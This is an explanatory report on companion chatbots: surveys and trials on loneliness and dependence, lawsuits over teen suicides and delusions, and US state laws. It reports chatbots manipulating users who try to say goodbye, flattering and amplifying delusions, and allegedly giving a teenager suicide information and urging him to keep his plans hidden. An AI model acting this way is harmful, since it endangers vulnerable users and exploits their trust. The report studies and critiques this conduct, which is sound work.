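In the WhatsApp experiment on romance scams, one participant called an AI "a very good listener" while believing it was human. Many people like the same quality in chatbots they know are software. Because they seek out these chatbots and often enjoy their company, harm is harder to establish than in a fraud. Researchers have to measure how lonely or dependent users are after weeks or months, and estimate how they would have fared without the chatbot.

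### How many people use chatbots for company

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in November 2026, found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who turn to AI for company also have friends.

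*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure for the United States, where roughly three-quarters of teenagers have used an AI companion and more than half use one at least a few times a month. Surveys differ in what they count as a companion, which probably explains part of the gap.

In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which participants took before a month-long AI trial run with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most users went to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, not to apps sold as companions. If the daily rate holds for all of the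 UK's roughly 55 million adults, about two million of them use AI this way every day. The true number may be lower, because people who sign up for an AI trial are probably keener on AI than average.

### How dependence could develop

Suppose a student is miserable at midnight after an argument with her flatmate. Her friends are asleep, but a chatbot replies within seconds and will discuss the argument for as long as she likes. It will probably take her side, since developers train models partly on people's ratings of single replies, and people tend to like warmth and agreement. If the app has a memory feature, it stores facts from earlier chats and gives them to the model again, so the chatbot can bring up the flatmate the next evening. The model can also write affectionate messages, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people express affection.

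The student knows she is typing to software, but she may still feel that somebody cares. In the 1960s, people spent hours confiding in ELIZA, a program that did little more than turn their statements into questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that fluent, responsive language normally comes from people, so readers sense a mind behind it, and compares this to seeing a face in a cloud.

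The student may therefore tell the chatbot a lot about herself. The sympathy she gets makes her feel better and gives her a reason to come back the next time she is upset. If she does this instead of talking to the flatmate or ringing a friend, she loses some of the contact that keeps friendships going. She may then feel lonelier, which gives her another reason to open the app. Researchers call this loss of human contact "displacement". Much of the case against companion chatbots depends on displacement, because a user who chats only when nobody else is around doesn't lose any human contact by doing so.

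A chatbot's memory may matter less than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. Those participants saw it as slightly more like a friend, but they did not find it more likeable or engaging.

The chatbot's warmth mattered more in their trial, and chatbots have been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest in the user. The average score rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

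### When users say goodbye

A company that profits from long conversations has a reason to discourage users from ending them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o, a language model, posed as a human user who chatted with the companion and then said goodbye. Human reviewers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

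Some replies complained that it was too soon to leave, or hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photo. Others expressed hurt at being abandoned, pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. More than a third of the farewells drew one of these replies. One companion app, Flourish, produced none.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app. The increase is so large partly because most people stop typing once they have said goodbye. The experiment shows that an app can keep people chatting when they are trying to leave, but a few extra messages don't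 amount to dependence.

### Relief after a conversation

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. The best-known evidence comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced people's loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to a person did. A chatbot told to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none, so empathy seems to account for much of the relief.

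In a week-long version of the experiment, people felt less lonely after each daily chat. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely after the chat than a control group. The control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because the daily questions about their feelings seemed caring. Without a control group, the chatbot would have appeared to help more than it did. The analysis excluded anyone who missed a day, and those people may have benefited less from the chats.

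People with little company may have the most to gain. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot. The programme reported a decline in loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told Fortune that a chatbot cannot replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing". A pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

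### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

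People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures. Press reports often quote this result, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse scores, because lonelier people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of warmth more directly. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They then strengthened or weakened this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very affectionate. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

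At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people with a warm version were sadder when their conversations ended than people with a cold one, by an average of six points over the month, and this gap widened. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, even as their liking for the chatbot faded. Psychologists distinguish this kind of wanting from liking.

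About 23% of participants came to miss the AI more while enjoying it less. Roughly one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. The pattern could be an early sign of dependence, but it is far from a diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI.

Warm versions had no detectable effect on people's social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once.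 The personal conversations may therefore have failed to help without doing damage, although Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the two groups at random.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) compared a chatbot with a human, which neither of these trials did. Its participants were 296 students in their first semester at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each texted another student chosen at random, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

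Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did, but students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The human partners also had the advantage of having met briefly in person, according to Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026), which notes too that most participants were not very lonely to begin with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) adds that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, and that chatbots could still help people with fewer chances to socialise.

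A smaller trial also found no overall effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

The largest trial, reported in Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), did find harm. The researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate dinner alone more often, though Osmonbekov reports that they found their AI conversations pleasant. In their registered plan,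 *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected to be able to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically clear effect could still be small.

The chatbot may not be the only cause. The French participants had to discuss personal matters every day, and dwelling on problems can make people feel worse whoever is listening. Fréget suggested to Fortune that AI conversations may prolong rumination. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

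Studies that instruct people to use AI may also miss benefits for those who want it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 457 people chose a human or an AI partner and then talked to one or the other, regardless of their choice. AI support had an advantage only among those who had chosen it.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked whether participants were still sending messages to ChatGPT.

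Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap was 0.16. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations Zhao and colleagues collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. But practical uses may also replace human contact, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe might otherwise have phoned their mother. When the 14-day group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to people for help or conversation that they would have sought from AI. About 42% described some improvement, and another 42% described little or no change.

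The experiment is good evidence that AI can displace human contact even when people aren't looking for a companion, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected two weeks without AI to be good for them. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey. If those who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the result would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured.

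People who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, which is also odd. If AI use causes loneliness, heavy users should usually have gained the most. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

The trials disagree less than they first appear to, because they compare different things.

| Trial | People | Length | What it compared | Result for loneliness |
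|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Different ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm and cold chatbots | No detectable difference |
| Li | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student, journal | Down 9% with a student, 2% with the others |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Chatbot and word games | No overall difference |
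| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Daily personal AI chats and life as usual | Higher with AI chats |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days and one day without AI | 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days |

Only the last two of the six studies both compare more AI use with less AI use or with people's ordinary lives and have enough participants to detect a small effect. Their results point towards harm. None of the six found that a chatbot reduced loneliness over several weeks more than the alternative did.

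### Whether loneliness comes first

People who use chatbots for company are lonelier on average, but loneliness may be the reason they started. In a French survey by the research centre CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI this way said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 1,100 Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. People with fewer social ties were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. Such use was associated with lower well-being, especially among those who used the chatbots intensively, confided in them a lot and had little human support. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested in the headline of its summary that AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users. A survey taken at one moment can't establish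 that they do, because unhappy people with few friends may be the ones who confide most in a chatbot.

Surveying the same people repeatedly gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Answers to a single question about emotional isolation suggested that isolation and chatbot use influenced each other. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel slightly more isolated later, and those who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more later.

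Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of social connection, and found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected people later felt. This weakens the case that chatbots were harming people's social lives, although a single question about isolation may detect short-lived feelings that a broader measure misses. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could be responsible. A divorce, for example, could make someone lonelier and also leave them more time to use a chatbot.

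*Living with AI Companions* covers a similar period but focuses on Character.AI. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using the service. Those who had used it intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and to use it more for companionship. Intensive use at that point was associated with less time spent with other people in person and lower well-being.

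These links were weak. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The indirect link, through continued use, was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of earlier use. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same survey, so someone who stopped going out because of a chatbot would look the same in their data as someone who became depressed, stopped going out and then chatted more.

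### Why a comforting chat can leave someone lonelier

A chatbot can relieve loneliness every evening and still increase it over several months. Suppose a user scores 40 on a 100-point loneliness scale. Each chat lowers his score by six points for an hour or two, but he sees his friends a little less, and his usual score rises by one point a week. After eight weeks, he starts the evening's chat at 48 and finishes it at 42, still lonelier than he was before he first used the app.

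An experiment that measures loneliness right after a chat would detect the six-point drop, while a survey at another time would detect the eight-point rise. This could explain how people in the French trial enjoyed their conversations and still became lonelier. Another possible explanation is that the appeal of a warm chatbot wears off, as Kirk and colleagues found. Relief from loneliness may also remove the discomfort that would have prompted someone to call a friend. Folk compares chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant in the moment but less nourishing than human company.

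The long-run effect therefore depends heavily on what the chatbot replaces, and an average across users can hide these differences. A widower who would otherwise spend the evening alone has little company to lose, so the chatbot may do him no added harm and may even help. A teenager who stays in her room with a chatbot while her friends meet could lose a good deal of company.

### What small effects mean across many users

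Most people would not notice a change of 0.10 standard deviations in their own loneliness, but it could still matter across a large population. If 10% of people are severely lonely, loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and using AI raises everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations, the severely lonely share would rise to about 11.9%. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 1.9 million more people. This is an illustration of scale rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the result from Zhao and colleagues' paid American volunteers holds for everyone and lasts, and no one has shown either.

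The same average could also come from severe harm to a few people. If 5% of users became lonelier by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.10 standard deviations. Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, and OpenAI acknowledges that averages across the platform may not reveal effects on this group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) looked for these effects by analysing conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users, alongside the MIT and OpenAI trial.

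Volunteers for a trial may also differ from the people at greatest risk. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users may well have refused. Rare crises, including the deaths and delusions that led to recent lawsuits, would barely show up in any of these averages.

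## Suicides, delusions and the lawsuits over chatbots

Lawsuits can help show what happened to one person in a crisis, because they bring to light chat logs, medical histories and company records. But a complaint includes only what one side selects from that material, and the main rulings so far have decided only whether the cases can go ahead. In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988. In Britain and Ireland, Samaritans answers calls on 116 123.

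### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters.

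His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died. The chatbot replied in character to messages that a person might have recognised as a warning.

The app could have caused Sewell's withdrawal, or the withdrawal could have been an early sign of an illness that made the app more appealing to him. Both could also be true. Garcia's lawyers would have had to persuade a jury that the app contributed to his death.

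The companies argued mainly that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that Character.AI was not a "product" under product liability law. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to a free-speech website run by MTSU, a Tennessee university. Legal Newsline reports that she faulted the companies for not explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. They could still make that argument later in the case. She also accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, which gives chatbot companies another way to claim free-speech protection.

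For product liability purposes, Conway treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lies in its design, not in the ideas or expressions it contains, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. A failure to check users' ages would seem to be a design defect, while a character's opinion about death would not. Many disputes will fall in between, because how a company trains a model influences what the model tends to write.

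In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and the court filings contained no admission of liability. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law still listed the case as active in February. If the parties complete the settlement, no jury will decide what caused Sewell's death and no appeals court will review Conway's ruling on speech, which other judges are free to reject.

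### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Edelson's *Complaint* (2025), written by their law firm and a legal non-profit, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about ways to end his life and offered to help him write a note. It also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden.

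His parents also allege that OpenAI could have recognised the danger. Its automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but OpenAI never ended a conversation. The same system gave a risk score of zero to a photograph he sent shortly before he died. The complaint contrasts this with how ChatGPT handles copyright, where it refuses requests for the full text of a book.

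OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

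A jury would have to read the conversations in order, because the counts each side cites can mislead. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but that count could include messages advising him to call a suicide helpline. Similarly, 100 suggestions to seek help don't show that ChatGPT was safe if its other replies undermined them.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the case either, since harmful replies may do the most damage to someone already at risk. Under California law, his parents generally have to show that a defect in ChatGPT or OpenAI's negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in his death, but they don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause.

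That decision may be years away. In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that by July there were about two dozen suits and lawyers expected 50 or more.

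### The suits that followed

Many of the later suits concern adults. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) describes suits filed on a single day in November 2025, some by bereaved families and others by people who blamed ChatGPT for delusions that led to involuntary commitment, debt or damage to their careers.

Other suits involve violence. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, one in federal court and the other in state court. Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. Seeborg pointed out that a chatbot could have caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions without also causing Soelberg's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

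In April 2026 the Raines' law firm filed seven more suits for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Edelson (2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance. If the families can prove that, their case would depend more on how OpenAI should have responded to a warning than on what ChatGPT wrote to the attacker.

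One of the newest cases may test OpenAI's argument about earlier risk factors. In October 2026, lawyers sued over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had discussed philosophy with ChatGPT for about three months. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI can't cite a documented illness. But teenagers often hide distress, so the lack of a recorded history doesn't prove that he was well before he used ChatGPT.

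Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. These accusations could be easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, because a state may be able to show that OpenAI misled the public without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death.

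### How a chatbot could reinforce a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Suppose a man who has barely slept for three days tells a chatbot that he has found a hidden code in number plates. A friend would probably be worried, but a chatbot trained to be agreeable may call the idea interesting and suggest what the code could mean. He takes the suggestion as confirmation and comes back with more number plates. If the chatbot has a memory of past conversations, it may bring up the code the next day as an established fact.

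In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model named in many of the lawsuits, because its replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a person with a growing delusion is likely to have.

The psychiatrist Joe Pierre has treated and written about such cases. In Frances and Pierre (2026), an interview in *Psychiatric Times*, he counts at least 10 known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025. They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of these ten people died by suicide. Like other counts of reported cases, this one probably misses many.

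Doctors' case reports offer more medical detail. In 2025 Pierre and three colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot at first told her this was impossible, but later encouraged the idea and assured her she wasn't crazy. One of the October 2026 lawsuits, brought by Mariah Hill, also involves a woman who longed to communicate with someone who had died.

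The woman in the case report recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. She became ill again after she stopped taking it, went back on prescription stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily. She had gone without sleep before the first episode. Stimulants and lack of sleep can both contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot may have shaped her delusion, helped to cause it, or both.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, and his colleagues searched the notes of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients, about one in 1,400, whose chatbot use might have been harmful, most often because it seemed to worsen delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff don't routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about a delusion that would have worsened anyway. Some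 notes described uses that seemed helpful, such as learning about an illness.

In 2025 Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues directly tested how chatbots respond to delusions. They wrote 16 conversations in which a simulated user becomes steadily more deluded over 12 messages, and ran them on eight models. They scored each reply 0 if it brought the user back to reality, 1 if it went along with the delusion and 2 if it amplified it. The average score was 0.91. The models suggested help or another safety measure in only about a third of the replies where one was appropriate, and they did worse when the user only hinted at the danger.

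OpenAI reported that after it updated GPT-5 in October 2025, 91% of the model's replies met its standards in a test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the test and the standards, and it made the conversations deliberately hard, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how often suicidal users get a good answer. These results are more than a year old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models may do better or fail in different ways.

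### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups can overlap.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, and a bad reply to any of them could matter. But the estimate is sensitive to small detection errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false cases. It could also miss people who only hint at their plans.

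Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused these crises. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. At that rate, about 11 million ChatGPT users would make a plan each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some would mention it to ChatGPT, perhaps because they were afraid to tell a person.

OpenAI could learn more about cause and effect from its own product tests. When a company tests a new version on randomly chosen users, it can compare them with users who still have the old one. If signs of psychosis were more common among users given a more flattering model, the model would be the likely cause.

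### Failing to help, making things worse and raising the rate

In public arguments about these cases, people often conflate three claims: that a chatbot failed to help someone, that it made the person worse, and that chatbots have made suicide or psychosis more common.

Failure to help is the easiest to judge, because a chat log shows whether the replies addressed the danger and pointed to help. If the Raines' account is accurate, ChatGPT repeatedly failed to help their son. A chatbot that merely fails to help may leave someone no worse off than if it had never existed, but it adds harm if the person would otherwise have confided in someone who could have helped.

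The most persuasive evidence that a chatbot made things worse is a reply that changed what the person knew, believed or did. The alleged advice to Adam Raine to keep his plans hidden matters because he had just written about letting someone find out. In cases of delusion, doctors can ask whether the belief began before the heavy chatbot use and whether it faded when that use stopped. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and intense delusions. He alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into them, so a court would have to separate the chatbot's effect from the course of his illness.

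National statistics are too coarse to settle these cases. The United States recorded about 49,500 suicides in 2022 and about 49,300 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. If chatbots had contributed to 100 additional deaths, the total would have risen by only 0.2%, far less than it often changes from year to year. The total also doesn't show any deaths that chatbots prevented. In a study published in 2024, Stanford researchers surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports are as hard to verify as a family's belief that a chatbot caused a death.

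## Rules for companion chatbots

A lawsuit over a chatbot starts after someone is hurt and may take years, but US states have begun to write rules that apply before anyone is hurt. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted eleven states with chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that these laws have much in common, although they differ on details such as how often a chatbot must remind people that it is a machine.

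| Law | Reminders | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Every three hours for everyone | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Every three hours for minors | January 2026 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Every three hours for minors | January 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Every hour for minors, every three hours for adults | January 2027 |
| Idaho, S 1297, and Nebraska, LB 525 | Every three hours for minors | July 2027 |

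California has since passed SB 1119, a much stricter law for children. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and most of its requirements take effect in July 2027.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

Most people who turn to AI for comfort use general-purpose assistants, so a law that covers only apps sold as companions would miss them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. An assistant that both drafts a user's emails and consoles him would not seem to qualify for that exemption.

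New York's definition is narrower because it covers only systems that also ask unprompted emotional questions. According to MultiState, most state laws exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could use that exemption even if millions of people confide in it. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for the radio network NPR that technology companies were trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products would be exempt.

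### Disclosure and breaks

Under SB 243, a company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them, and it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

These notices are meant to weaken users' sense that they are talking to someone, and to interrupt long sessions. There is little reason to expect a large effect, since people confided in ELIZA knowing it was a program, and Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up when Sewell Setzer used it. A reminder might help more when someone has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious, but no large trial appears to have tested this.

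The three-hour interval is also long. A teenager who opens an app six times a day for half an hour might never see a reminder. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, conversations of five to ten minutes were enough for some people to start missing the AI more while enjoying it less, and those conversations were too short to trigger even Washington's hourly reminders.

### Crisis protocols

SB 243 forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot unless the company has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of it. Every state law that MultiState compared requires referrals. Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island cover threats to other people.

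Referrals address a weakness, since the models Au Yeung and colleagues tested often failed to suggest help. But if the Raines' account is right, preventing harmful replies matters more than adding referrals to them.

Adam's Law goes further when a company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a duty to alert parents. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, read it as letting the company choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An alert could matter a great deal to a child who is hiding distress from their family, but some children might stop confiding in anyone if they expected their parents to find out, and an alert could endanger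 a child with an abusive parent.

### Sexual content, flattery and manipulation

When a company knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. Adam's Law covers more of the behavior that makes a chatbot feel like a partner. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulative replies that tend to foster reliance or isolate a child from friends and family. Washington's law bars chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors or asking them to spend money to continue the relationship, IAPP's *A view from DC* reports.

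These limits have better experimental support than the reminders. De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, and Kirk and colleagues linked warmth to sadder partings. Both experiments used adults, so the size of the effect on children is unknown. "Excessive" flattery is also hard to define. Regulators could make the rule on manipulation easier to enforce by repeating the De Freitas test every year. They would send each app the same set of farewells and publish the share that got a manipulative reply.

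Adam's Law also requires protective default settings for children that only a parent can change, including time limits, no push notifications and no lasting memory of conversations. The evidence for the memory setting is weaker, since memory made little difference to how much people liked or used the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Turning memory off could stop a chatbot from reinforcing a delusion day after day, but it could also leave the chatbot with no record that a child had mentioned self-harm days earlier.

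### Age checks and bans for minors

SB 243's protections for minors apply only if the company knows the user is one, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Under Adam's Law, a company must determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child.

Apps will mostly depend on a separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, to learn users' ages. A parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and the device passes an age bracket to each app: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The parent doesn't have to upload photo ID, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. A child who borrows an adult's phone could still be classed as an adult.

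The signal may not be available when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. Without it, the company must meet a standard that California's attorney general is still writing. Under the draft, companies can use facial age estimation, government ID, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but they can't simply ask for a date of birth.

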